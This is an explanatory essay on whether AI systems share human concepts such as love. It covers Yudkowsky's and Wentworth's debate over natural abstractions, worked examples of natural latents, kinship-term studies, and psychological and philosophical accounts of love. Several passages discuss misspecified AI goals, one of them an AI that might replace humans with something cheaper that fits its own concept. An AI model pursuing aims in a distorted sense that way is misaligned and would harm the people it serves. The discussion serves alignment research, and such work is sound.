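# Do AI Systems Share Human Concepts Such as Love? What the Answer Means for Specifying Values

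## What is being asked when we ask whether an AI has the concept of love

Whether an artificial intelligence shares human concepts is a question in AI safety research, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm. It draws on much older work in philosophy and psychology about what concepts are. Love is a good test case because people often use the word, or related words such as care and kindness, to describe how they would like an AI to behave, and the description helps only if something in the system corresponds to it. A chatbot can define love, write a sonnet about it and advise a teenager in love. Researchers disagree about how much these abilities reveal about the system's internal concepts.

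In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that a superhuman AI would kill everyone. In item 33, he claims that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". His example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, and he made two claims about it that are easy to confuse. The first is that nobody can read the model, because it consists of enormous tables of numbers, a problem that better tools might solve. The second is that reading it would not help much, because what lies behind the numbers is "very likely, incredibly alien" and would not translate into human thinking, which better tools could not change.

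Item 33 contains no argument that AI concepts are alien. The closest is the argument in the item before it that words trace only the surface of human thought, so a system that learns from words never gets the underlying processes to copy. That is a reason to expect AI systems to work differently from human minds, but it doesn't by itself show that their concepts differ. Different mechanisms can sort things into the same groups, as when a pocket calculator and a schoolchild agree about which numbers are even.

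John Wentworth, a researcher who studies how minds form abstractions, replied in June 2024 with *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. By a "delta" he means a small difference in belief that accounts for most of the other differences between two people's views. His best guess at the delta was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide range of learners arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts as people do. Wentworth gave the view he attributed to Yudkowsky a probability of "maybe about 10-20%".

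Wentworth also worked out what would follow if Yudkowsky were right. In the extreme case, a human concept has no faithful translation into the AI's own terms, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. Neither an English instruction nor a statement of human values could then reach the AI with its meaning intact. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever fit its own nearest category, and might replace us with something that also fit but took fewer resources. Wentworth wrote that a 99 per cent probability of doom seems reasonable to him in that world. If most human concepts can be translated at a tolerable length, technical approaches to safety become viable again. He conceded that the extreme case is a simplification, and that the more likely problem is a translation that exists but is long, so that builders would need great precision to instil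 it. In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky was more measured than he had been in 2022. He said he would not be surprised to find the concept of an electron among an AI's thoughts, but he expected much larger differences wherever a concept's boundary depends on the mind that uses it.

This question matters for safety because an AI whose concept of love, or of a person, differs from ours may pursue something nobody intended when we give it an aim in those words. Matching concepts would at least let people inspect and instruct the system in shared terms.

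### Concepts, ontologies and representations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts and sets out the main accounts of what they are. Most cognitive scientists take a concept to be a mental representation, something in the mind that stands for cats or for love. Philosophers who are wary of mental representations take it to be an ability instead. On their account, having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Other philosophers identify concepts with meanings, which they take to be abstract objects that different minds can grasp.

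For an AI, the choice between the first two accounts matters in practice because an examiner can test for an ability from outside but has to look inside the system to find a representation. A system can also have one without the other. Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess computer that can sensibly be described as thinking it good to get its queen out early, although its program contains no representation with that content.

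A concept can be defined, for animals and machines as well as people, as a distinction that a mind or model draws and uses to predict, reason or choose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts* explains that researchers who study animals often ask whether an animal's responses generalise across a whole category, and that some also look for processing that goes beyond the merely perceptual. A parrot that squawks "love" at one particular red heart has not met that standard. A model comes much closer if it treats as alike the word "love", a father's night beside a hospital bed and a long marriage that the text never calls loving, and if this likeness changes its predictions.

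Having a concept does not require having a definition. "Bachelor" breaks down into "unmarried" and "man", but the theory that concepts in general have this structure has been disputed for decades. A person may have the concept of love without being able to define it, and reciting a dictionary definition does not show that a model has the concept.

An ontology is the full set of concepts in which a mind or model represents the world. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential-risk site, gives examples that include atoms and the void, quantum mechanics, and tables, chairs and people. It adds that one agent may have several ontologies, as humans do. Ontologies matter, according to the essay, because an agent's goals refer to things in its model of the world. A machine whose only aim is to maximise the number of paperclips must have paperclips in its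 world model. By the same reasoning, a machine whose aim is that people should love one another must have both people and love in its model. An agent's ontology can also change. In one of the essay's hypothetical cases, an AI has well-made safety rules about human beings but later stops believing that human beings exist.

We can find out what ontology a person has by asking, but this works only if the person has a language, is honest and already shares our ontology in rough outline. With animals we have to guess from behaviour, and the guesses stay ambiguous. The essay's example is its author's dog, which may or may not really love its owner, or even have a representation of a human being. Language models can talk, but we can't assume that they are honest or that they share our ontology, so researchers also examine their internals.

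Researchers who look inside a language model find numbers. As Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* explains, the model turns the text it receives into a large set of intermediate values, called activations, and computes its output from them. An internal representation of a concept is a pattern in those values that appears when the concept is relevant and affects the output. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The pattern they extracted for "sad" makes the model more likely to produce "grief", "tears" and "lonely". They stress that these patterns don't imply that the model feels anything. A system might likewise have the concept of love without feeling anything, much as a scholar of romance might understand love without ever having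 been in love.

### How a language model comes by its concepts

Developers train a language model on a vast body of mostly human writing, such as fiction, conversations, news and forum threads, rather than writing a definition of love into it. The model is a network of adjustable numbers that start out more or less random. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. The penalty for that prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that did come next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. A procedure called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the network's numbers in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Pre-training consists of repeating these steps over an enormous quantity of text.

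Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one. A network that can tell these emotions apart will predict the text more accurately, so pre-training favors models that represent the emotional states of the people in it.

Developers then train the network to write the part of an assistant. For instance, they reward correct answers to math problems and responses that another AI model rates as good. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the result to an author writing a character in a novel. Developers cannot specify what the character should do in every situation, so the network fills the gaps with what it learned about people during pre-training. An assistant may therefore sound worried about a user even though nobody deliberately trained it to.

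Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a system trained on human text need not think as we do. In his view, predicting human text is a different and harder task than being a human, so it would be surprising if the same style of thinking solved both. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, on the companion website to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, makes a similar point by contrasting the machinery for being one person with the machinery for predicting many. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that one should expect very unhuman thinking, but he distinguished two possibilities that the training task leaves open. A model might do its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, or *by way of* predicting what a human would say. In the latter case, much of that thinking could use human concepts, whatever the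 surrounding machinery is like.

It is also a mistake to infer from the training task, as some people do, that a model has no concepts and merely guesses words. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that this confuses levels of description. At the level where a language model predicts the next token, a human predicts the next sense datum, and few would conclude that humans have no idea of love. The training task does not settle whether a model's concepts are alien, familiar or missing, so we have to examine the models to find out.

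### Three questions

The quarrel between Yudkowsky and Wentworth runs together matters that call for different evidence:

1. Would a learner form the concept of love without human data?
2. Does a system that learned from human text represent the concept?
3. Does the system use the concept in its own goals?

Whether a learner would form the concept of love unaided depends on what the world, or the learner's task, makes worth noticing. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that an advanced AI that had learned to recognise dogs would probably keep something like our concept of a dog, since there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than to track the features we track. It also suggests that an AI's concepts in fundamental physics would be alien to us. The concept of a pawn would not occur to anyone who was not already inventing chess. Love might be like the dog, conspicuous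 to any careful observer of life on Earth, or like the pawn, useful only to those who take part. Wentworth's hypothesis bears on this question because it concerns a wide range of learners. Measurements on a model trained on human writing about love cannot establish the hypothesis by themselves, because the model may have taken the distinction from that writing.

Yudkowsky's remark about GPT-3, by contrast, was about a system that had been trained on the letters. Experiments can help answer the question for such a system, though conversation alone is weaker evidence than it seems. In the comments under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one reader objected that language models plainly can communicate and reason about humans to some extent, so they must understand the human ontology. The reply described a hypothetical AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its simulation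 includes people, but its reasoning never uses the concepts "person" or "love". It talks to us by working out which sounds from its loudspeaker lead to which results. To give it an instruction about love, we would have to specify the instruction in terms of quantum fields.

The reader was unpersuaded, objecting that such a machine could predict how people would answer if asked what counts as love, and could do the translating itself. That seems right, but until the machine had some reason to do so, the distinction would play no part in how it reasoned or chose. The example's defender admitted to playing devil's advocate, and nobody in the exchange expected a strong AI to simulate the world in this way. The example is useful because it shows that competent talk about love does not logically guarantee a representation of love.

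The remaining question is whether the concept figures in the system's goals. It does when the system chooses actions for their effect on the thing the concept stands for, and a system can represent love very well without doing that. Suppose a model that has only been pre-trained receives the first half of a letter from a woman whose husband died in the spring. She has written that she still puts out two cups in the morning. To predict the next line, the model has to distinguish grief from absent-mindedness and connect the grief with a long marriage. Even if it gives high probability to the exact words she wrote, the penalty used to train it measured only how well its probabilities matched the text, and the widow's well-being played no part. The same grasp of love and loss would also help the model predict what a swindler who courts widows for their savings would write to win her trust.

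Training as an assistant complicates the example, since developers now reward the model for answering the widow kindly. Sofroniew and colleagues found that patterns for emotion concepts influence what Claude does in its role as the assistant. But a pattern can make a reply tender without the model aiming at the widow's good. To tell whether the model is aiming at her good, one would have to see what it does when tenderness conflicts with it, for instance when she asks for help writing a loving letter to send the swindler with a cheque.

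## What makes a concept natural

We can invent a word for any collection of things. For example, "troon" could mean anything that is either a tree or the moon. Its meaning would be clear, but the word wouldn't be useful. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide range of learners should arrive at the concept "tree" but not "troon", so proponents of the hypothesis need to explain the difference. There are several definitions of a natural concept, but most work better for trees than for love.

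### Goodman's riddle and Lewis's natural properties

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the problem in the 1950s with an invented colour word. A thing is *grue* if it is green and examined before some future date *t*, or if it is blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support predicting that the first emerald dug up after *t* will be green and that it will be blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that to learn from experience, we have to distinguish predicates that we may project onto new cases from those that we may not.

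Goodman's own test was entrenchment, which is how much a word has been used in past predictions. "Green" is far more entrenched than "grue." "Tree" and "love" also pass, since people have been making predictions with these words or their equivalents for thousands of years. But entrenchment depends on a community's habits. Suppose that to "loate" someone is to love them until the end of this year and despise them afterwards. If forty years of kindness have convinced a woman that her husband loves her, those years are equally good evidence that he loates her. She is right to ignore that possibility, but surely not because English speakers have never used the word. And a machine with other habits would have other entrenched words, so the test gives us no reason to expect different learners to agree.

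In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis looked for the difference in the world instead. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains, he held that there is a property for every set of actual and possible objects, so "troon" picks out a property just as "tree" does. A few properties are perfectly natural, and the rest are natural to lesser degrees. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* gives the example of negative charge, which Lewis would call much more natural than the property of being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis gave physics the central role in finding the perfectly natural properties. He thought that all other properties could be explained in terms of these, including, as *Naturalness of Properties* mentions, being an animal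 or being wooden. On the usual reading, a property is less natural the longer its shortest definition in perfectly natural terms.

"Tree" does badly by this standard. Oaks are more closely related to strawberry plants than to pines, so no evolutionary group contains all the trees and nothing else. A definition in terms of charge and mass would have to cover every way in which plants have come to grow tall on a woody stem. A definition of love would have to cover every arrangement of matter that amounts to loving, so it would presumably be even more complicated. "Tree" still ranks above "troon" on Lewis's account, because a definition of "troon" would include a definition of "tree" as well as one of "moon". But the ranking doesn't help us decide whether love is more natural than infatuation, since nobody can write out either definition.

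### Simplicity and similarity

One could keep the idea that natural concepts have short definitions without requiring that the definitions use the vocabulary of physics. The length of a definition then depends on the language. A thing is *bleen* if it is blue and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is green and nobody does. For us "green" is one word, and defining "grue" takes a clause with a date in it. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise.

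The length of a thing's shortest description differs by at most a fixed number of symbols between any two general-purpose programming languages, because a programmer can always add a program that translates one language into the other. That difference hardly matters for a very large body of observations, but it matters a good deal for a single concept, since the translator may be longer than the concept's description. "Love" has a short description in a language that already has words for wanting and for another person's good. In a language that has only positions and momenta, as in Wentworth's extreme case, the description may be too long to be practical.

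The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors describes concepts with geometry instead of definitions. In his conceptual spaces, each dimension is a respect in which things can differ, and points that lie close together are similar. A region counts as natural only if it is convex. As Strößner explains in *Criteria of naturalness in conceptual spaces*, this means that any point between two points in the region is also in the region. The region for green is convex, but the region for grue is not once we add time as a dimension, because it jumps from green to blue at *t*.

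The criterion works best for colours. According to Hernández Conde in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors applies it to properties within one domain and treats concepts as bundles of such properties. An evolutionary argument supports convexity for colour words, but Strößner points out in *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces* that the argument does not carry over easily to nouns such as "apple", which cover several domains. "Tree" is also such a noun, but it seems to meet the criterion anyway, since something midway in height and shape between a birch and a palm would still be a tree.

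Whether love meets the criterion depends on how we draw the space. Suppose we score relationships out of ten for passion and for concern. A newly infatuated student might get 9 for passion and 1 for concern, and a daughter nursing her elderly father 1 and 9. Halfway between them, at 5 and 5, might be two colleagues who get on well and flirt a little. If the student and the daughter feel love but the colleagues do not, the region for love has a gap, and by the criterion we should replace "love" with two concepts. If we instead use a single dimension, how much the other person matters, love may well form one unbroken stretch. Douven and Gärdenfors (2019), in *What are natural concepts?*, propose that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. That would rule out badly chosen dimensions, but we can't say which design is best without knowing what the space is for.

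### Information that matters at a distance

In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth said that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world, which he distinguished from the internal organisation of the learner. He starts from the claim that most details of a thing never affect anything far away. An astronomer predicting a planet's orbit can treat the star as a point with a mass, because nothing else about the star makes much difference at that distance. On this account, a natural concept keeps the information relevant far away and drops the rest.

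"Tree" fits the account well. The exact position of each leaf on an oak makes no difference to anything across the field or a year later, but the presence of a large tree affects where the grass grows and where the jays feed. Love also fits, if we count distance in time and circumstance. What a mother said to her son at breakfast one day soon stops mattering, but her love for him helps predict what she will do when he calls from a hospital twenty years later.

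Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned a version of this idea into mathematics. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations by means of a latent, a hidden variable in the agent's model, and the two latents may be quite different. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. The mediation condition is that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ:

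P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

So once we know Λ, learning X₁ gives us no further help in predicting X₂. The redundancy condition is that either part alone is enough to work out Λ, to within a small error ε:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains when we know X₁. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. We can determine the temperature from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, examining one chunk gives us almost no further information about another chunk far away.

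The paper's main theorem is that if one latent is redundant and another mediates, the mediating latent determines the redundant one. X₁ and X₂ each suffice to fix the redundant latent, so they share that information, and the mediator accounts for everything they share. When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about the redundant latent, given the mediator, is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. One example in the paper is a coin of unknown bias, tossed in two batches of 1,000. Knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a response to the paper, gives a shorter algebraic proof of the same theorem.

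The translation result assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, divide their observations into the same two parts, and each have a latent that mediates between the parts. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" half holds because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each mediates between the two. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from either one alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other.

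The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes exact agreement about predictions. It also guarantees less than one might hope. If Bob uses X₁ as his latent, he has only a record of half of what he saw. Alice's concept is a function of that record, but Bob has never drawn her distinction, much like the imaginary machine that models people as quantum fields. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that real systems would behave differently. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so their intuition, which they do not prove, is that a system with limited capacity should tend to represent it.

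"Tree" satisfies only half of the definition. Let X₁ be a plant's leaves and X₂ its stem. Either is usually enough to tell whether the plant is a tree, so "tree" is redundant. But it does not mediate, because among trees, needles go with resinous trunks and lobed leaves with oak bark. A concept would have to be about as specific as "Scots pine, about forty years old" to make leaves and trunk nearly independent. The main theorem still implies that anyone whose concepts fully explain how leaves and stems go together has the information needed to tell trees from other plants.

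### A bond and ten behaviours

Whether love would pass depends on how well behaviour reveals it, which we can quantify in an invented example. Suppose two people have a bond with probability 0.5, and an observer may notice ten behaviours. Five are public, such as exchanging gifts and sitting together at weddings. The other five are private, such as waiting up for the other person and remembering what frightens them. Each behaviour occurs with probability 0.8 if there is a bond and 0.3 if there is not, independently of the others in either case, so mediation holds exactly.

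If the observer sees one of the behaviours, the probability of a bond rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73, and if that behaviour is absent, it falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or 0.22. When *k* of *n* behaviours occur, the odds in favour of a bond are (0.8/0.3)ᵏ × (0.2/0.7)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. An observer who checks all ten behaviours should therefore conclude that there is a bond if at least six occur.

| Behaviours checked | Correct verdicts | Uncertainty left about the bond |
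|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.81 bits |
| 3 | 84% | 0.55 bits |
| 5 | 89% | 0.38 bits |
| 10 | 96% | 0.16 bits |

All ten behaviours are equally informative, so it does not matter which ones the observer checks. Two observers who each check five, with none in common, will still reach the same verdict about 81 per cent of the time.

The theorem guarantees less than this might suggest. If X₁ is one set of five behaviours and X₂ the other, the error in redundancy is 0.38 bits, and the limit on Alice's uncertainty, given Bob's latent, is 0.76 bits, when she began with only one bit. With twenty behaviours in two groups of ten, the limit falls to 0.32 bits. Grouping also matters, as Wentworth and Lorell point out for the rolls of a die. If we treated each behaviour as a separate observation, the error would be 0.81 bits and the limit would exceed Alice's original uncertainty. So the bond is a reasonably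 natural latent for someone who knows the couple well, but a poor one for a passer-by.

Now suppose that in half of all communities custom prescribes the five public behaviours, whether or not people have a bond. In those communities, each behaviour occurs with probability 0.95 between people with a bond and 0.55 between people without one. In the other communities, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.3, so each behaviour taken alone looks the same as before, but the bond no longer mediates. If we know that two people have no bond, the chance that they exchange gifts is 0.3. If we also learn that they sit together at weddings, it rises to 0.51, because the seating is evidence that their community's custom prescribes these behaviours.

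To restore mediation, an observer needs two latents, one for the bond and one for the custom. Somebody who saw only public behaviour would have little reason to separate them, because a bonded pair in a community without the custom shows each public behaviour with probability 0.65, and an unbonded pair in a community with it does so with probability 0.55. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, an observer can tell them apart 59 per cent of the time from all five public behaviours, barely better than chance, and 89 per cent of the time from the five private ones. An observer who started with a single concept, perhaps attentiveness, would split it into affection and good manners after seeing the private behaviour.

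The split also depends on how the observer divides the evidence. If X₁ contains all the public behaviours and X₂ all the private ones, the bond still mediates on its own, since custom affects only X₁. If each part contains some of both kinds, the observer needs custom as well. The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the evidence.

### Kinship terms as a measured case

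Nobody has measured love in this way across the world's languages, but kinship terms are a fairly close substitute because they name relationships that every society has. In 2012, Charles Kemp and Terry Regier tested whether these terms balance simplicity and informativeness well. Moving from one word for all relatives toward a separate word for each makes a language more informative but harder to learn.

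They measured complexity by description length. They chose a set of basic notions, such as parent and female, and counted the fewest rules needed to define all of a language's kinship terms from it. English needs 15 rules, and Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, needs 24. They measured informativeness by how much more information a hearer needs to identify the relative the speaker means. After hearing "my grandmother", the hearer needs one more bit if the speaker is equally likely to mean either of two women. They averaged this amount over relatives, weighted by how often people mention each one.

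Kemp and Regier had complete data on kinship terms for 487 languages, which used 410 different systems out of about 10⁵⁵ that are possible in theory. Most of the 410 came close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and informativeness, where a system cannot be made simpler without becoming less informative. When Kemp and Regier swapped labels between parts of the family, for instance between grandparents and grandchildren, the altered system was usually worse than the real one. *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology* lists several other domains in which researchers have since reported the same kind of balance, including colour terms, number terms and quantifiers.

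The study's count of rules depends on the choice of basic notions, as any description length does, and its frequencies came only from English and German texts but were applied to every language. In a commentary on the study, Levinson (2012) added that social functions and common descent from earlier cultures also shape kinship categories.

Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Discrete Object Naming*, estimated separate frequencies for English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese. They also replaced the count of rules with the amount of information that a speaker's word carries about the relative. In their framework, information loss cannot fall below a certain line, and it reaches that line when the listener interprets each word by applying Bayes's rule to the speaker's own usage. All four languages reach the line with such a listener, but so would any vocabulary, even a bad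 one, so the result is not evidence that the languages' categories are good.

Le and colleagues also ran a more relevant experiment, in which one neural network named a relative and another guessed which relative the name referred to. Neither had any human words to copy. The resulting naming systems came closer to the line than human languages did with a simulated listener that departed from Bayes's rule at a rate of 1 per cent. But the researchers had given both networks a family tree already marked with sex and relative age, and they picked the stage of training at which accuracy was closest to that of people. Efficient kinship terms can evidently arise without imitation, but the experiment could not test whether a network would arrive at the distinctions of sex and relative age on its own.

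Many different systems can balance simplicity and informativeness. *Predictive Structure Emerges During the Generalisation of Kin Terms to New Referents* gives the example of Omaha, a Siouan language, in which one word covers a father, his brother and his brother's son. The Indonesian *kakak* covers an older sibling of either sex.

### Whether the learner's data decide

This variety points to the general objection that the concepts a learner forms depend on what it has observed and what it wants to do. Languages that use one word for both snow and ice tend to be spoken in warmer countries, according to a large analysis of linguistic and weather data cited in *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization*. Even temperature depends on the observer to some extent. A gas's temperature can be estimated from any chunk that contains a great many molecules, but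 a creature that examined single molecules could not recover it from any one of them.

The objection applies to AI systems as well. A collection of photographs, scans and text, however large, consists of what people thought worth recording, captured with instruments that people designed. If separately trained networks end up with similar concepts, the reason may be that they were trained on similar data.

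Wentworth replies that where people grow up affects which concepts they acquire, but the environment still determines which concepts there are to acquire. People who have never encountered snow have no concept of it, but they soon recognise it as a distinct thing when they go somewhere snowy. He also expects that enough data would outweigh most differences in learners' starting assumptions. The invented example supports his view. Observers who see only public behaviour form one concept, while those who also see private behaviour form two. Neither group has any use for a concept that covers the couples who showed exactly the third, fourth and ninth behaviours on the list, because it would not help them predict anything else.

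It seems right that the environment supplies a limited set of candidate concepts and that the learner's data and purposes select from it, but this is a weaker claim than that all learners converge on the same concepts. Even after 10⁵⁵ possible kinship systems are narrowed to a few hundred, an Omaha speaker and an English speaker still differ over whom the word for "father" covers. The candidates also depend on which part of the world the learner observes, so love is a candidate for a learner that observes human families but not for one that observes only rocks and weather.

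If an AI's aim is specified in terms of love, it matters which concept the AI takes "love" to mean. The available concepts include affection and good manners, and very likely loyalty and infatuation. An AI that had learned about human bonds mainly from wedding speeches and thank-you letters might select good manners, because that concept would help it predict similar texts.

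## What people mean by love

English speakers use "love" for many different feelings. A man may say that he loves pizza, his wife and his oldest friend, and listeners understand that he doesn't feel the same way about all three. We need to know what the human concept of love is before we can judge whether an AI's concept matches it, and the people who study it disagree.

### Four kinds of love

Psychologists commonly distinguish four kinds of love between people. Prinzing summarises them in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, which proposes making an AI love humanity. Passionate or romantic love is the state of being in love, and physical attraction and sexual desire typically trigger it. Attachment love is affection for one particular individual. Companionate love is found between close friends and family members. It involves caring, trust, honesty and respect, and a person can feel it for many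 others at once. Compassionate love, also called altruistic or selfless love, arises when someone sees that another person is in distress or need. Not everyone uses these names the same way. In *A Cross-Cultural Perspective on Romantic Love*, Jankowiak and Fischer (1992) treat "attachment" as another name for the companionship that follows passion.

Caring love is lasting concern for another's good for that person's own sake. It includes companionate love, and compassionate love if the compassion lasts. The compassion of a passer-by who helps a stranger up from the pavement may not. Passion and attachment don't count by themselves. A man may long for a woman while giving little thought to how her life is going, and a two-year-old who screams when his mother leaves the room wants her back for his own sake. The kinds often occur together. A woman whose husband is ill may desire him, depend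 on him, enjoy his company and want him to recover for his own sake, and she will call all of it love.

### Typical features and a necessary one

By the 1980s, psychologists had tried and failed to define love by a set of features shared by all cases of love and by nothing else. In her 1986 thesis, *Prototype analysis of the concepts of love and commitment* (a title she reused for a 1988 paper), Fehr tested her proposal that love is instead a prototype concept. Such a concept has typical features, some more central than others, but no set of defining features, and its borders are blurred.

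Fehr ran six studies. She asked people to list the features of love, then asked a second group to rate how central each feature was. The second group tended to give higher ratings to the features that the first group had listed more often. In a memory test, people tended to "remember" central features that she had never shown them, but not peripheral ones. She also found that hedges such as "sort of" sounded odd with central features and natural with peripheral ones. For example, if trust is central to love and a racing heart is peripheral, it should sound odd to say that two lovers sort of trust each other, but natural to say that their hearts sort of race.

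The last two studies were about whole relationships. The central features applied better to more loving types of relationship, while the peripheral features showed no such trend. People also thought that violating a central feature harmed love more than violating a peripheral one. Fehr concluded that people can use the word "love" in a predictable and orderly way without being able to define it.

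According to Prinzing's review, trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect are consistently found to be central to love, and these are features of companionate love. *The Concept of Love Viewed From a Prototype Perspective* (Fehr and Russell, 1991) reports six further studies, which found that kinds of love range from better to poorer examples, with no sharp border between the poorest examples and things that aren't love. Companionate love was the most typical kind. Even when Regan, Kocan and Whitlock (1998), in *Ain't love grand! A prototype analysis of the concept of romantic love*, asked people to list the features of romantic love specifically, trust was among the most common answers, along with sexual attraction or desire, and acceptance or tolerance.

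As Prinzing reports, Hegi and Bergner (*What is love?*, 2010) described relationships that lacked some feature and asked people how contradictory it would be to say that the couple loved each other anyway. People consistently found this very contradictory only when the missing feature was "investment in the well-being of the other, for his or her own sake". Bergner, Davis and colleagues (*Characteristics of romantic love*, 2013) followed this up with four studies and 390 participants at two sites. They argue that romantic love may have a definition after all, with care for the partner's well-being foremost among its essential characteristics. They distinguish it from a *good* romantic relationship, which on their evidence has typical features but no essential ones. If Fehr's participants had good relationships in mind when they listed trust and honesty, both sets of results could be correct.

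The two pictures are also compatible in other ways. Love could have a definition even though people can rank examples of it. "Odd number" has an exact definition, and most people would probably still call 7 a better example than 2,359. One necessary feature also isn't enough to define love. A good nurse wants her patients to recover for their own sakes, but she doesn't love them. Love must therefore involve something besides concern, and the rest may well be a cluster of typical features.

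The two accounts do conflict when concern is missing. Suppose a student thinks about a classmate all day but does not care whether she is happy. On Fehr's account, he might still love her, because other features of love could make up for the missing concern, though his would be a poor example of love. On Hegi and Bergner's account, he does not love her at all. An AI with Fehr's concept could count enough passion and loyalty as love, however little concern came with them. The contradiction test seems better suited to settling this, because centrality ratings cannot distinguish a very important feature from an indispensable one.

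*Prototype views of emotion concepts*, a note on the website for psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, suggests that people who answer such surveys construct a prototype on the spot from bits of memory, which may not accurately summarize the whole category. *Love is heterosexual-by-default* (Thorne, Hegarty and Hepper, 2020) reports a finding that fits this suggestion. Across four studies with 685 participants, some people listed the features of romantic love in general, while others listed its features in lesbian, gay or heterosexual couples. The general lists from heterosexual participants resembled the lists for heterosexual couples more than those for same-gender couples. A man and a woman were probably the first example that came to mind, and the finding doesn't show that these participants think two women cannot love each other.

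### Love as a term of praise

"Love" may also be what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. The writer bell hooks held that love cannot coexist with abuse or neglect. If ordinary speakers agree with her, two people who know all the same facts about a couple could still disagree about whether the couple love each other, because they disagree about what is good.

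Earp, Do and Knobe, in *The Ordinary Concept of True Love*, tested a version of this idea for the phrase "true love". In their first experiment, 481 Americans each read one of sixteen descriptions of a couple, Mario and Jasmine. The descriptions varied in intimacy, passion, commitment and what the researchers call realness. When realness was high, Mario said he sometimes felt that the relationship was the only real thing in his life. When it was low, he said he needed to think about it. Participants then rated the relationship from 0 to 100 as an example of prototypical love and as an example of true love. After controlling for the other factors, realness accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the true love ratings, but only 6.5 per cent in the prototypical love ratings.

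So true love is evidently not just very typical love. The experiment is less convincing about realness itself, because a man who has to think about whether his relationship feels real also sounds half-hearted. The researchers also excluded a third of their recruits, who had wrongly answered a question about whether Mario felt certain the relationship was real.

The second experiment used cases on which people were likely to disagree: a passionate couple who are sometimes violent, two elementary school children, and a professor and a student. Each of the 285 participants read about one couple and rated how real and how good the relationship was, and whether it was true love. Earp and colleagues conclude that both realness and goodness affect judgements of true love. People may well be more willing to call a bad relationship "love" than "true love", so the result doesn't show that hooks is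 right about love in general. But it suggests that an AI could not reproduce people's judgements of true love without knowing something about their values.

### Four philosophical accounts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on love is mainly about the love of persons, which it roughly describes as caring about a particular individual, as that individual, and for their own sake. Philosophers since the ancient Greeks have distinguished eros, agape and philia, though recent writers often blur these distinctions. The entry groups modern theories into four accounts: union, robust concern, valuing and emotion. Each plausibly describes some loves but has trouble with others.

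On the union account, people who love each other form a new entity, a "we". The Metaphysics of Love's *Metaphysics of Romantic Love Annotated Bibliography* summarises Robert Nozick's 1989 version, in which a couple pool their well-being, moods and decisions. Each acquires a new identity while keeping the old one, and the couple would not survive if one partner were replaced. Unrequited love is hard to explain on this account. Suppose a man has loved a colleague for ten years without telling her. They have never pooled anything, so there is no "we". One could reply that love is the wish to form a "we", but if she is happily married and he is glad of it, he may not wish for that either.

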